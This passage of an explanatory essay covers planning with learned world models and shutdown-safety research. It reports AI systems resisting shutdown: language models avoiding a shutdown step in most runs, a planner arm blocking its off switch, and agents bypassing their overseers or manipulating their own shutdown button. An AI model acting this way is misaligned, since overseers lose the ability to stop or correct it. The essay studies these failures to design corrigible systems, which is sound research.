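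The two problems differ when there are only finitely many policies, as in the house. Skalse and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, there is then always a non-constant reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. No such guarantee holds for world models. The 2026 paper's counterexample has two situations, each with one rewarded action, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and the third does so in only one situation. Every world model ranks these three correctly.

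So the counterexample is harmless. The guarantee fails there because it requires a model whose ranking differs from the true one without reversing any pair, and in this task every model's ranking matches the true one. The paper leaves open which finite tasks have such a model, so a designer with a fixed list of plans has neither general assurance nor proof of danger.

### How far ahead the damage stays bounded

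Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also defines a tolerance. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the model and the world disagree about some pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the predicted and true probabilities of what happens next. No reversal can then exceed $\varepsilon$ if the planning horizon is at most

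$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, so $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a horizon of 10 steps. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 1, the most that a single step can earn, a $\delta$ of 1% allows 11 steps and a $\delta$ of 0.01% allows 101. A simpler but slightly overcautious rule is to stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ steps. Under either rule, a model has to become about 100 times more accurate before designers can safely plan ten times further ahead.

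The theory assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that observes the state completely, so it doesn't strictly apply to an arm with a camera. Engineers also couldn't measure $\delta$, because it is the model's largest error across all states and actions. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, $\delta$ is 1 and the formula guarantees only two steps at the same tolerance, however good the model is elsewhere.

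These results also don't show how bad exploitation will be. The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the loss will be large. In two exploitable examples from the paper, each with a maximum total reward of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed for 8.8 and 8.5. Skalse and colleagues also warn that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

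*Fidelity Regret* (2026) tested whether searches find the reversed pairs. It had language models propose designs, scored them with a simulator that needs little compute, and measured the loss with other simulators. When the first simulator's top-ranked designs were poor, more search raised the loss from 0.56 to 0.67. When they were the best designs, more search lowered the loss from 0.31 to 0.20. The loss rose only when the language model received the first simulator's scores as feedback. So more search helps or hurts depending on whether the simulator ranks the top candidates correctly, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

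### What the remedies cost

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the same Wall problems, without replanning.

| Change | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| None (300 plans in each of 30 rounds) | 39% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% |
| Three times as many plans per round | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stopping at the best round | 56% |
| Penalty when five predictors disagree | 61% |
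| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Model retrained on labels corrected with the simulator | 82% |

Stopping early reached the same 56% when the researchers chose the stopping round using separate problems, so builders could do this in practice. On TwoRoom, stopping early brought no gain, and limiting the actions lowered success from 77% to 70%.

The penalty for disagreement uses an ensemble, a group of predictors trained separately in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Engineers have to train and run every predictor, and they lose good plans where the predictors disagree only for lack of data. Predictors that learn from the same wrong labels can also agree on a wrong answer, which may be why the ensemble did worse than the check here.

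A planner can also penalize unfamiliar states directly, as *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* recommends. Smith and Winkler give a statistical reason for this caution. They propose moving each estimate toward the typical value, and moving less reliable estimates further. Suppose plans are typically worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A familiar plan has an estimate of 8 and a likely error of 1, while a strange plan has an estimate of 10 and a likely error of 3. The adjusted values are 7.4 and 6.5, so the familiar plan ranks higher.

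As Byrnes warned, the machine will then rarely try anything new. On Wall and Cube, nearly all the failed plans also had predicted end states as close to the training data as real frames are, so a penalty based only on the predicted end state would have missed them.

Shorter horizons also cause failures. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the real simulator, so that its predictions were perfect, but let it look only five steps ahead. On 16 simulated manipulation tasks, success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty. A learned model reached 40% at that distance, so prediction error caused few of the failures. The planner chose whatever brought it closer to the target within five steps, but many tasks require a detour first, such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it.

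Intermediate goals five steps apart avoid most of this loss, raising the learned model's success on whole tasks from 30% to 76%. But these goals came from an expert's demonstration of the same task. A person or a program has to supply them, and if a trained network does, that network partly determines what the system pursues.

Frequent replanning corrects the planner's estimate of the current state, but not its errors in predicting the future. In the same study, it raised success from 23% to 30% with five-step forecasts and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step forecasts. It takes computing time and works only if mistakes are reversible, since a new camera frame can't help the planner undo a broken cup. Replanning can also hide poor plans. On Wall, the ordinary planner succeeded 88% of the time when it replanned with searches of only 10 rounds, although its first plan succeeded just 54% of the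 time.

Limiting the search gives up some of the best plans in return for fewer errors. In the opening example, a planner that scores 3,000 plans and takes the highest-scoring one succeeds 5% of the time. If it picked at random from the top 30, it would succeed about 90% of the time, because about 27 of those would be good plans and 3 would be errors. But if only one plan in 10,000 worked, a random pick would almost always miss it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a related result for choosing among samples with a learned reward. When always taking the top score over-optimizes that reward, a softened choice has a tighter upper bound on its expected loss.

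A trained policy can also narrow the search. When Alrasheed and colleagues let a world model choose among eight action sequences proposed by a policy, success rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because none of the policy's proposals were good.

Engineers can also retrain the world model to remove the errors. Agrawal and colleagues first tried adding the planner's own trajectories, corrected by a simulator, to the training data. This made no difference for their gradient-based planner on Wall or Push-T. They then trained the model on small changes to states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible, and the planner's success rate rose from 80% to 96% on Wall and from 76% to 92% on Push-T. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026)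 trains a model to compare the effects of actions taken with those of actions not taken, which also reduced real planning error. These methods take away little ability because they don't restrict the planner, but the theorem still applies to the retrained model.

### A test before relying on a planner

The adversarial rate is easy to measure because it requires no changes to the planner:

1. Set aside about 50 problems, in a simulator or on a table that people can reset.
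2. Run the search once on each problem and save the plan after every round.
3. Execute each saved plan from the same starting position, and record its predicted cost, its true cost and whether it reached the goal.
4. Count the problems that any round solved, and find the share of them that the final plan failed.

When Tian and colleagues ran the test on separate problems of this kind, the planners that needed repair had rates above 10% and the others were below 8%. But finding no failures on so few problems is weak evidence. If the final plan succeeds on all 30 problems that at least one round solved, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Testing 50 problems with 30 rounds each takes 1,500 executions, or about 25 hours on a real arm at one minute each. Executing only every fifth round would cut that to five hours.

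The search should run longer in the test than it will in use. A test of the Wall planner that stopped at round 10 would have missed the decline, and the builders would have learned of it only after a faster computer let the planner search for more rounds.

In these experiments, a plan succeeded if it reached its goal. If the cost function includes a penalty for striking people, builders should also run every plan with a dummy hand, record the predicted and actual penalties, and look for plans whose actual penalty is much higher than predicted.

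## Keeping the system correctable and checking its plans

Tests with a dummy hand will miss some faults, so people also need to be able to stop the arm and change its objective after it starts work. Suppose the arm packs one cup a minute over an eight-hour shift, its objective counts the cups in boxes, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off after an hour. If it leaves the switch alone, it will pack 60 cups in the first hour and an average of 378 after that, for an expected total of 438. If it first spends a minute putting the switch out of reach, it loses one cup, but its expected total rises to 479. A planner that predicts both totals correctly will block the switch.

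The objective doesn't mention survival. An arm that sorted cups by color would face the same choice, because it can't sort anything once it is off. Changing the objective causes a similar problem. The planner scores every future by its current objective, so a plan in which engineers switch the arm to packing plates after the first hour also ends with only 60 cups.

### How far the argument reaches

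The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general version, called instrumental convergence, in 2012. Some means, such as staying in operation, help across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this combines a claim about what would be useful with a claim about what agents will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

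Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 that supports the first claim. Suppose switching off leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the arm choose among three: the cup in the box, on the shelf or on the table. If the four outcomes have different values, switching off is best in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those values to the outcomes. If a running arm could choose among 99 outcomes, switching off would be best in one of every 100 assignments.

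But designers don't pick an objective by shuffling values. Thorstad shows that the counting is fragile by replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same count, most objectives would now favor going there. Either this is a good prediction and there is an easy way to make machines harmless, or the count is a poor guide to what machines will value.

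A later theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad (2026) finds this implausible in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, because trained systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

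The incentive also depends on the objective and how far ahead the agent plans. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that receives negative rewards until it is off, then zero. It shuts itself down at once, which is fairly safe but useless. In the cup example, blocking the switch helps only if the planner counts cups beyond the 70th minute. Today's robot arms don't plan nearly that far ahead, but a critic that predicted costs for the rest of the day could restore the incentive.

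Designers could add a penalty for touching the switch. A penalty above 41 cups, the difference between the two totals, would outweigh the gain. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object that the planner would still benefit from finding a way to avoid shutdown that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

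Experiments give mixed evidence about whether language models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting altogether.

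Some of the resistance was therefore probably confusion about conflicting instructions. The models were also older, the task was harmless, and none of the models was a planner with a written objective. For such a planner, the incentive to resist follows directly from the arithmetic, so its designers have more reason to worry about it as the planning horizon grows.

### A machine that gains by asking

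*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot a reason to accept being switched off. As in other assistance games, the robot tries to maximize value for a person without being sure what that person values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the arm is about to put a cup in the box. This is worth 10 if the cup's owner has finished with it and −10 if not, and switching off is worth 0. If the arm is 60% sure that the owner has finished, acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If it waits for the owner to allow the delivery or switch it off, and the owner always decides correctly, waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

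| Arm's confidence that the owner has finished | Act at once | Wait, if the owner never errs | Wait, if the owner errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The gain from waiting shrinks from 4 to 0.1 as the arm becomes more confident. If the owner errs 5% of the time, the arm in the last row does better by not waiting. In this example, waiting stops helping once the owner is more likely to be wrong than the arm.

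Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs. They accept that deference is sometimes wrong; for example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

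The robot also has to treat the person's decision as evidence about what is valuable. If its world model represents presses of the switch as random, waiting never beats the better of the other two choices.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown even when the person overseeing it is rational and has the same aims, if the two see different things. For example, suppose only the arm can see whether the box is cracked and only the owner can see whether the cup is full, and each is independently true half the time. Packing the cup is worth 3 if it is empty, 1 if it is full and the box is sound, and −5 if it is full and the box is cracked. An owner who can't see the crack will refuse whenever the cup is full, since packing it is then worth −2 on average. If the arm always asks, the average result is 1.5. If it asks only when the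 box is cracked, the average is 1.75, so the arm does better by sometimes bypassing the owner. Some obvious remedies can make the problem worse, according to the paper.

### When the machine has finished learning

Each answer makes the arm more confident, which moves it to a lower row of the table. Yudkowsky objects that a machine that accepts correction only because it is uncertain will stop accepting it once it has learned all it expects to learn from people. This objection is known as fully updated deference.

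Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is supposed to pursue people's preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favorite color. It is unsure only about the color, so it might ask people about colors, but no answer would make it reconsider the paperclips. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about a machine told to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

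A defender could reply that the machine will end up doing what people want if its starting possibilities include the truth and it interprets the evidence correctly. Overriding a mistaken press of the switch would then help people, as with the toddler. I think this reply is valid, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got one of those assumptions wrong. If the arm considers only "the owner wants the cup in the box" and "the owner wants it on the shelf", it has no way to learn that the owner wants the cup left alone, so it will have to explain a press of the switch as a slip.

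### Compensating the machine for shutdown

Soares and colleagues looked for an objective that would make a machine accept shutdown whatever it had learned. They set five requirements. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, do nothing to prevent a press, do nothing to cause one, build only subsystems that obey the button too, and otherwise pursue its normal objective.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the arm's expected reward for carrying on is 10 and the reward for shutdown is 4, it gains by preventing shutdown. If the reward for shutdown is 12, it gains by provoking shutdown, perhaps by behaving dangerously. The shutdown reward would have to be exactly 10, and that figure changes as the arm works.

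Utility indifference, a technique from Armstrong, recalculates the payment for each action $a$. Let $U_N$ be the normal objective and $U_S$ an objective that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the machine scores $U_N$. If somebody does, it scores $U_S + f(a)$, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

The machine's expected score is then the same whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will shut down after a press and that it won't accept any loss on its normal objective to make a press more or less likely.

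The same compensation removes any reason to keep subsystems under control. Suppose the arm has to write software for a conveyor belt, and making the belt obey the button takes an extra second. The arm leaves that feature out, because the second is wasted if nobody presses the button, and if someone does, the compensation makes up for any loss the runaway belt causes.

The machine also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to odd behavior. In an example from the paper, a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. But the machine can build a small device that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula values this plan at 10 and the machine builds the device.

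Soares and colleagues concluded that no known objective met all five requirements. They also warned that "shut down" is hard to define for a machine in the middle of physical work. If the arm obeys the button by cutting its power while holding hot tea over someone's hand, it will scald them. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, later designed a safety layer that gives an advanced agent a reason to protect the layer's main parts. He supports the design with proofs and simulations, but the proofs cover non-hostile environments, and strong enough hostile forces could still break the layer.

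### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that an agent should have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length. An arm could prefer packing 60 cups in an hour to packing 50, but have no preference between either of these and packing 480 in eight hours.

Lacking a preference between two options differs from valuing them equally. A person may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none if the mint has chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single set of scores can represent those choices. Thornley defines a lack of preference by behavior, so an agent without a preference between two lengths chooses between them at random.

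From this condition and several others, he derives a rule for uncertain situations, called Neutrality+. If plans $X$ and $Y$ could both end at any of the same times $l$, the agent chooses $X$ whenever

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l),$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected value of plan $X$ if shutdown comes at time $l$. The probabilities of the different times don't appear. In the example below, blocking the switch cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 10% to 1%.

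| Plan | Cups if shutdown comes after one hour | Cups if the shift runs to the end | Expected cups | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 60 | 480 | 438 | 540 |
| Spend a minute blocking it | 59 | 479 | 475 | 538 |

An ordinary planner blocks the switch, but one that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone because blocking would mean one fewer cup at either length. The rule's main attraction is that it works the same way for an arm with a bad objective. Designers of a planning machine could in principle compute these sums directly if they had a forecast for every possible shutdown time, but a policy has to learn the pattern.

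Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained policies to do this in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same game many times without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$$r = \lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m},$$

where $i$ is the number of the current run, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect at this length. With $\lambda$ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long game in its first four runs gets 0.81 times the basic reward for choosing it again and 1.23 times for the short one. An earlier paper proved that the best policies under this reward choose evenly between the lengths and collect as much as possible at each.

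On new games, the trained agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing evenly. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting.

An updated paper, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tests two small language models in situations where delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at every length. Training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice in more than half of the situations, and afterwards it almost never was. These results are encouraging because the models hadn't trained on this kind of situation, but a 23% chance of interfering would be far too high for a machine working near people.

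Thorstad argues that an agent that ignores how long it will run gives up too much, because the benefits of running longer can be arbitrarily large. If an empty battery counts as shutdown, a neutral arm won't spend a minute plugging itself in, even if nobody objects. According to the updated account, the condition itself also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown, but exact copies would be neutral too, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

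### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards deference directly. Its objective is a weighted sum of five scores: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights differ enough that success at the task can't make up for a real violation of the other four, but they are finite, which avoids the paralysis that a strict ordering would cause.

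If the task score runs from −1 to 1 and an irreversible act carries a penalty of at least 0.1, weights of 35, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so with a weight of 35 the difference is 70 points. The task score has a weight of 1, so it can change the total by only 2.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, then does the task as well as it can within those limits. Unlike the result for the off-switch game, this holds even if the person makes mistakes. But the arm would then defer to the toddler too, and it would need approval for every action, which means asking every few seconds if it replans after every two movements.

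The theorem for many rounds is more limited than it first appears. It requires three safety margins to exceed $2\gamma B/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is how much a reward one step later counts and $B$ is the sum of the largest possible weighted scores. One of these margins is smaller than the fourth weight, $\alpha_4$. Since $B$ also includes three larger weights, $\alpha_4$ is less than a quarter of $B$, so

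$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B < \alpha_4 < \frac{B}{4} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma < \frac19 .$$

The guarantee therefore covers only planners that give almost no weight to the future, which have little reason to resist shutdown anyway. Even when $\gamma$ is 0.1, the bound on the chance of failure multiplies the system's learning and planning errors by more than a billion after ten rounds.

Nayebi offers proofs but no experiments, and lists robot control as an extension still to be done because a robot's possible actions are continuous. The arm's designers would also have to find the part of its world model that represents whether the switch still works, which is another case of ontology identification.

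### Checking a plan before it runs

These proposals all try to change what the machine has reason to do, but engineers can also put a separate check between the planner and the motors. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

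Suppose the specification says that the gripper must stay at least 3 centimeters from any hand. The planner proposes five movements, and the world model predicts distances of 30, 24, 18, 12 and 9 centimeters after each one. The model's error is guaranteed to grow by at most 2 centimeters per movement. In the worst case, the real distances are 28, 20, 12, 4 and −1 centimeters, where a negative number means a collision. The verifier approves the first four movements and rejects the fifth, even though its predicted distance of 9 centimeters is above the minimum.

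Checking the worst case guards against model exploitation, even if we don't know why the planner proposed a movement. But this protection depends on the 2-centimeter guarantee. If someone can move a hand 20 centimeters during one movement of the arm, the arm can hit the hand even though the proof is correct about the model.

Engineers can supply such guarantees far more easily for motors and joints than for trained networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a physicist could typically program a rocket's steering but couldn't write down the image processing they use to recognize their own mother. The arm needs both control and perception, since a verified path around a hand is useful only if the system has detected the hand. The same document lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says sound abstractions of physical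 laws are still hard to construct.

By February 2026, researchers had developed learned models whose abstraction error can be measured, and reinforcement learning that improves a policy with a safety guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites both, but still presents a general agent with a verifiable learned model as a vision. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction isn't enough to establish safety, because mistakes in sensing, memory, planning or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions.

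Specifying harm is just as hard. A rule about distance or force covers collisions but not a scald from spilled tea, a cup left where someone will trip over it, or a blocked fire exit. Designers can add a rule for each, but the guarantee never covers harms that nobody listed. A specification that requires the arm to rule out every possible injury may leave it with no approved movements.

Nayebi proves that no checker can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Someone could build an agent that breaks them if and only if a given program finishes running, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Over a fixed number of steps, a checker can decide the question efficiently with randomized methods. That suits an arm whose tasks take a minute better than a machine that runs for years, and the world model must still be certified.

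### A predictor that doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would help researchers understand the world, including problems in AI safety, but would have no goals of its own. A system that only estimates how likely a cup is to break gains nothing from the cup breaking or from staying switched on, provided its training rewards accurate estimates and not their effects.

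By using a predictor instead of an agent, people would give up the work that an agent does by itself. A predictor can estimate that a certain sequence of movements has a 95% chance of getting the cup into the box, but a person or another machine still has to choose the sequence and carry it out. The predictor also can't push the cup to see what happens, so it depends on others for data about cause and effect.

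Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail on agents that people build anyway. For the arm, it would estimate the chance that each proposed plan injures someone, and a simple rule would block any plan whose estimate exceeded a limit. This is less demanding than a formal proof, and it could cover harms that are hard to write as distances or forces. But the arm's planner would still have its own objective and could exploit the predictor's errors. Designers would also have to make sure the predictor estimates actual injury, including injury to a person whose hand is out of the camera's view.
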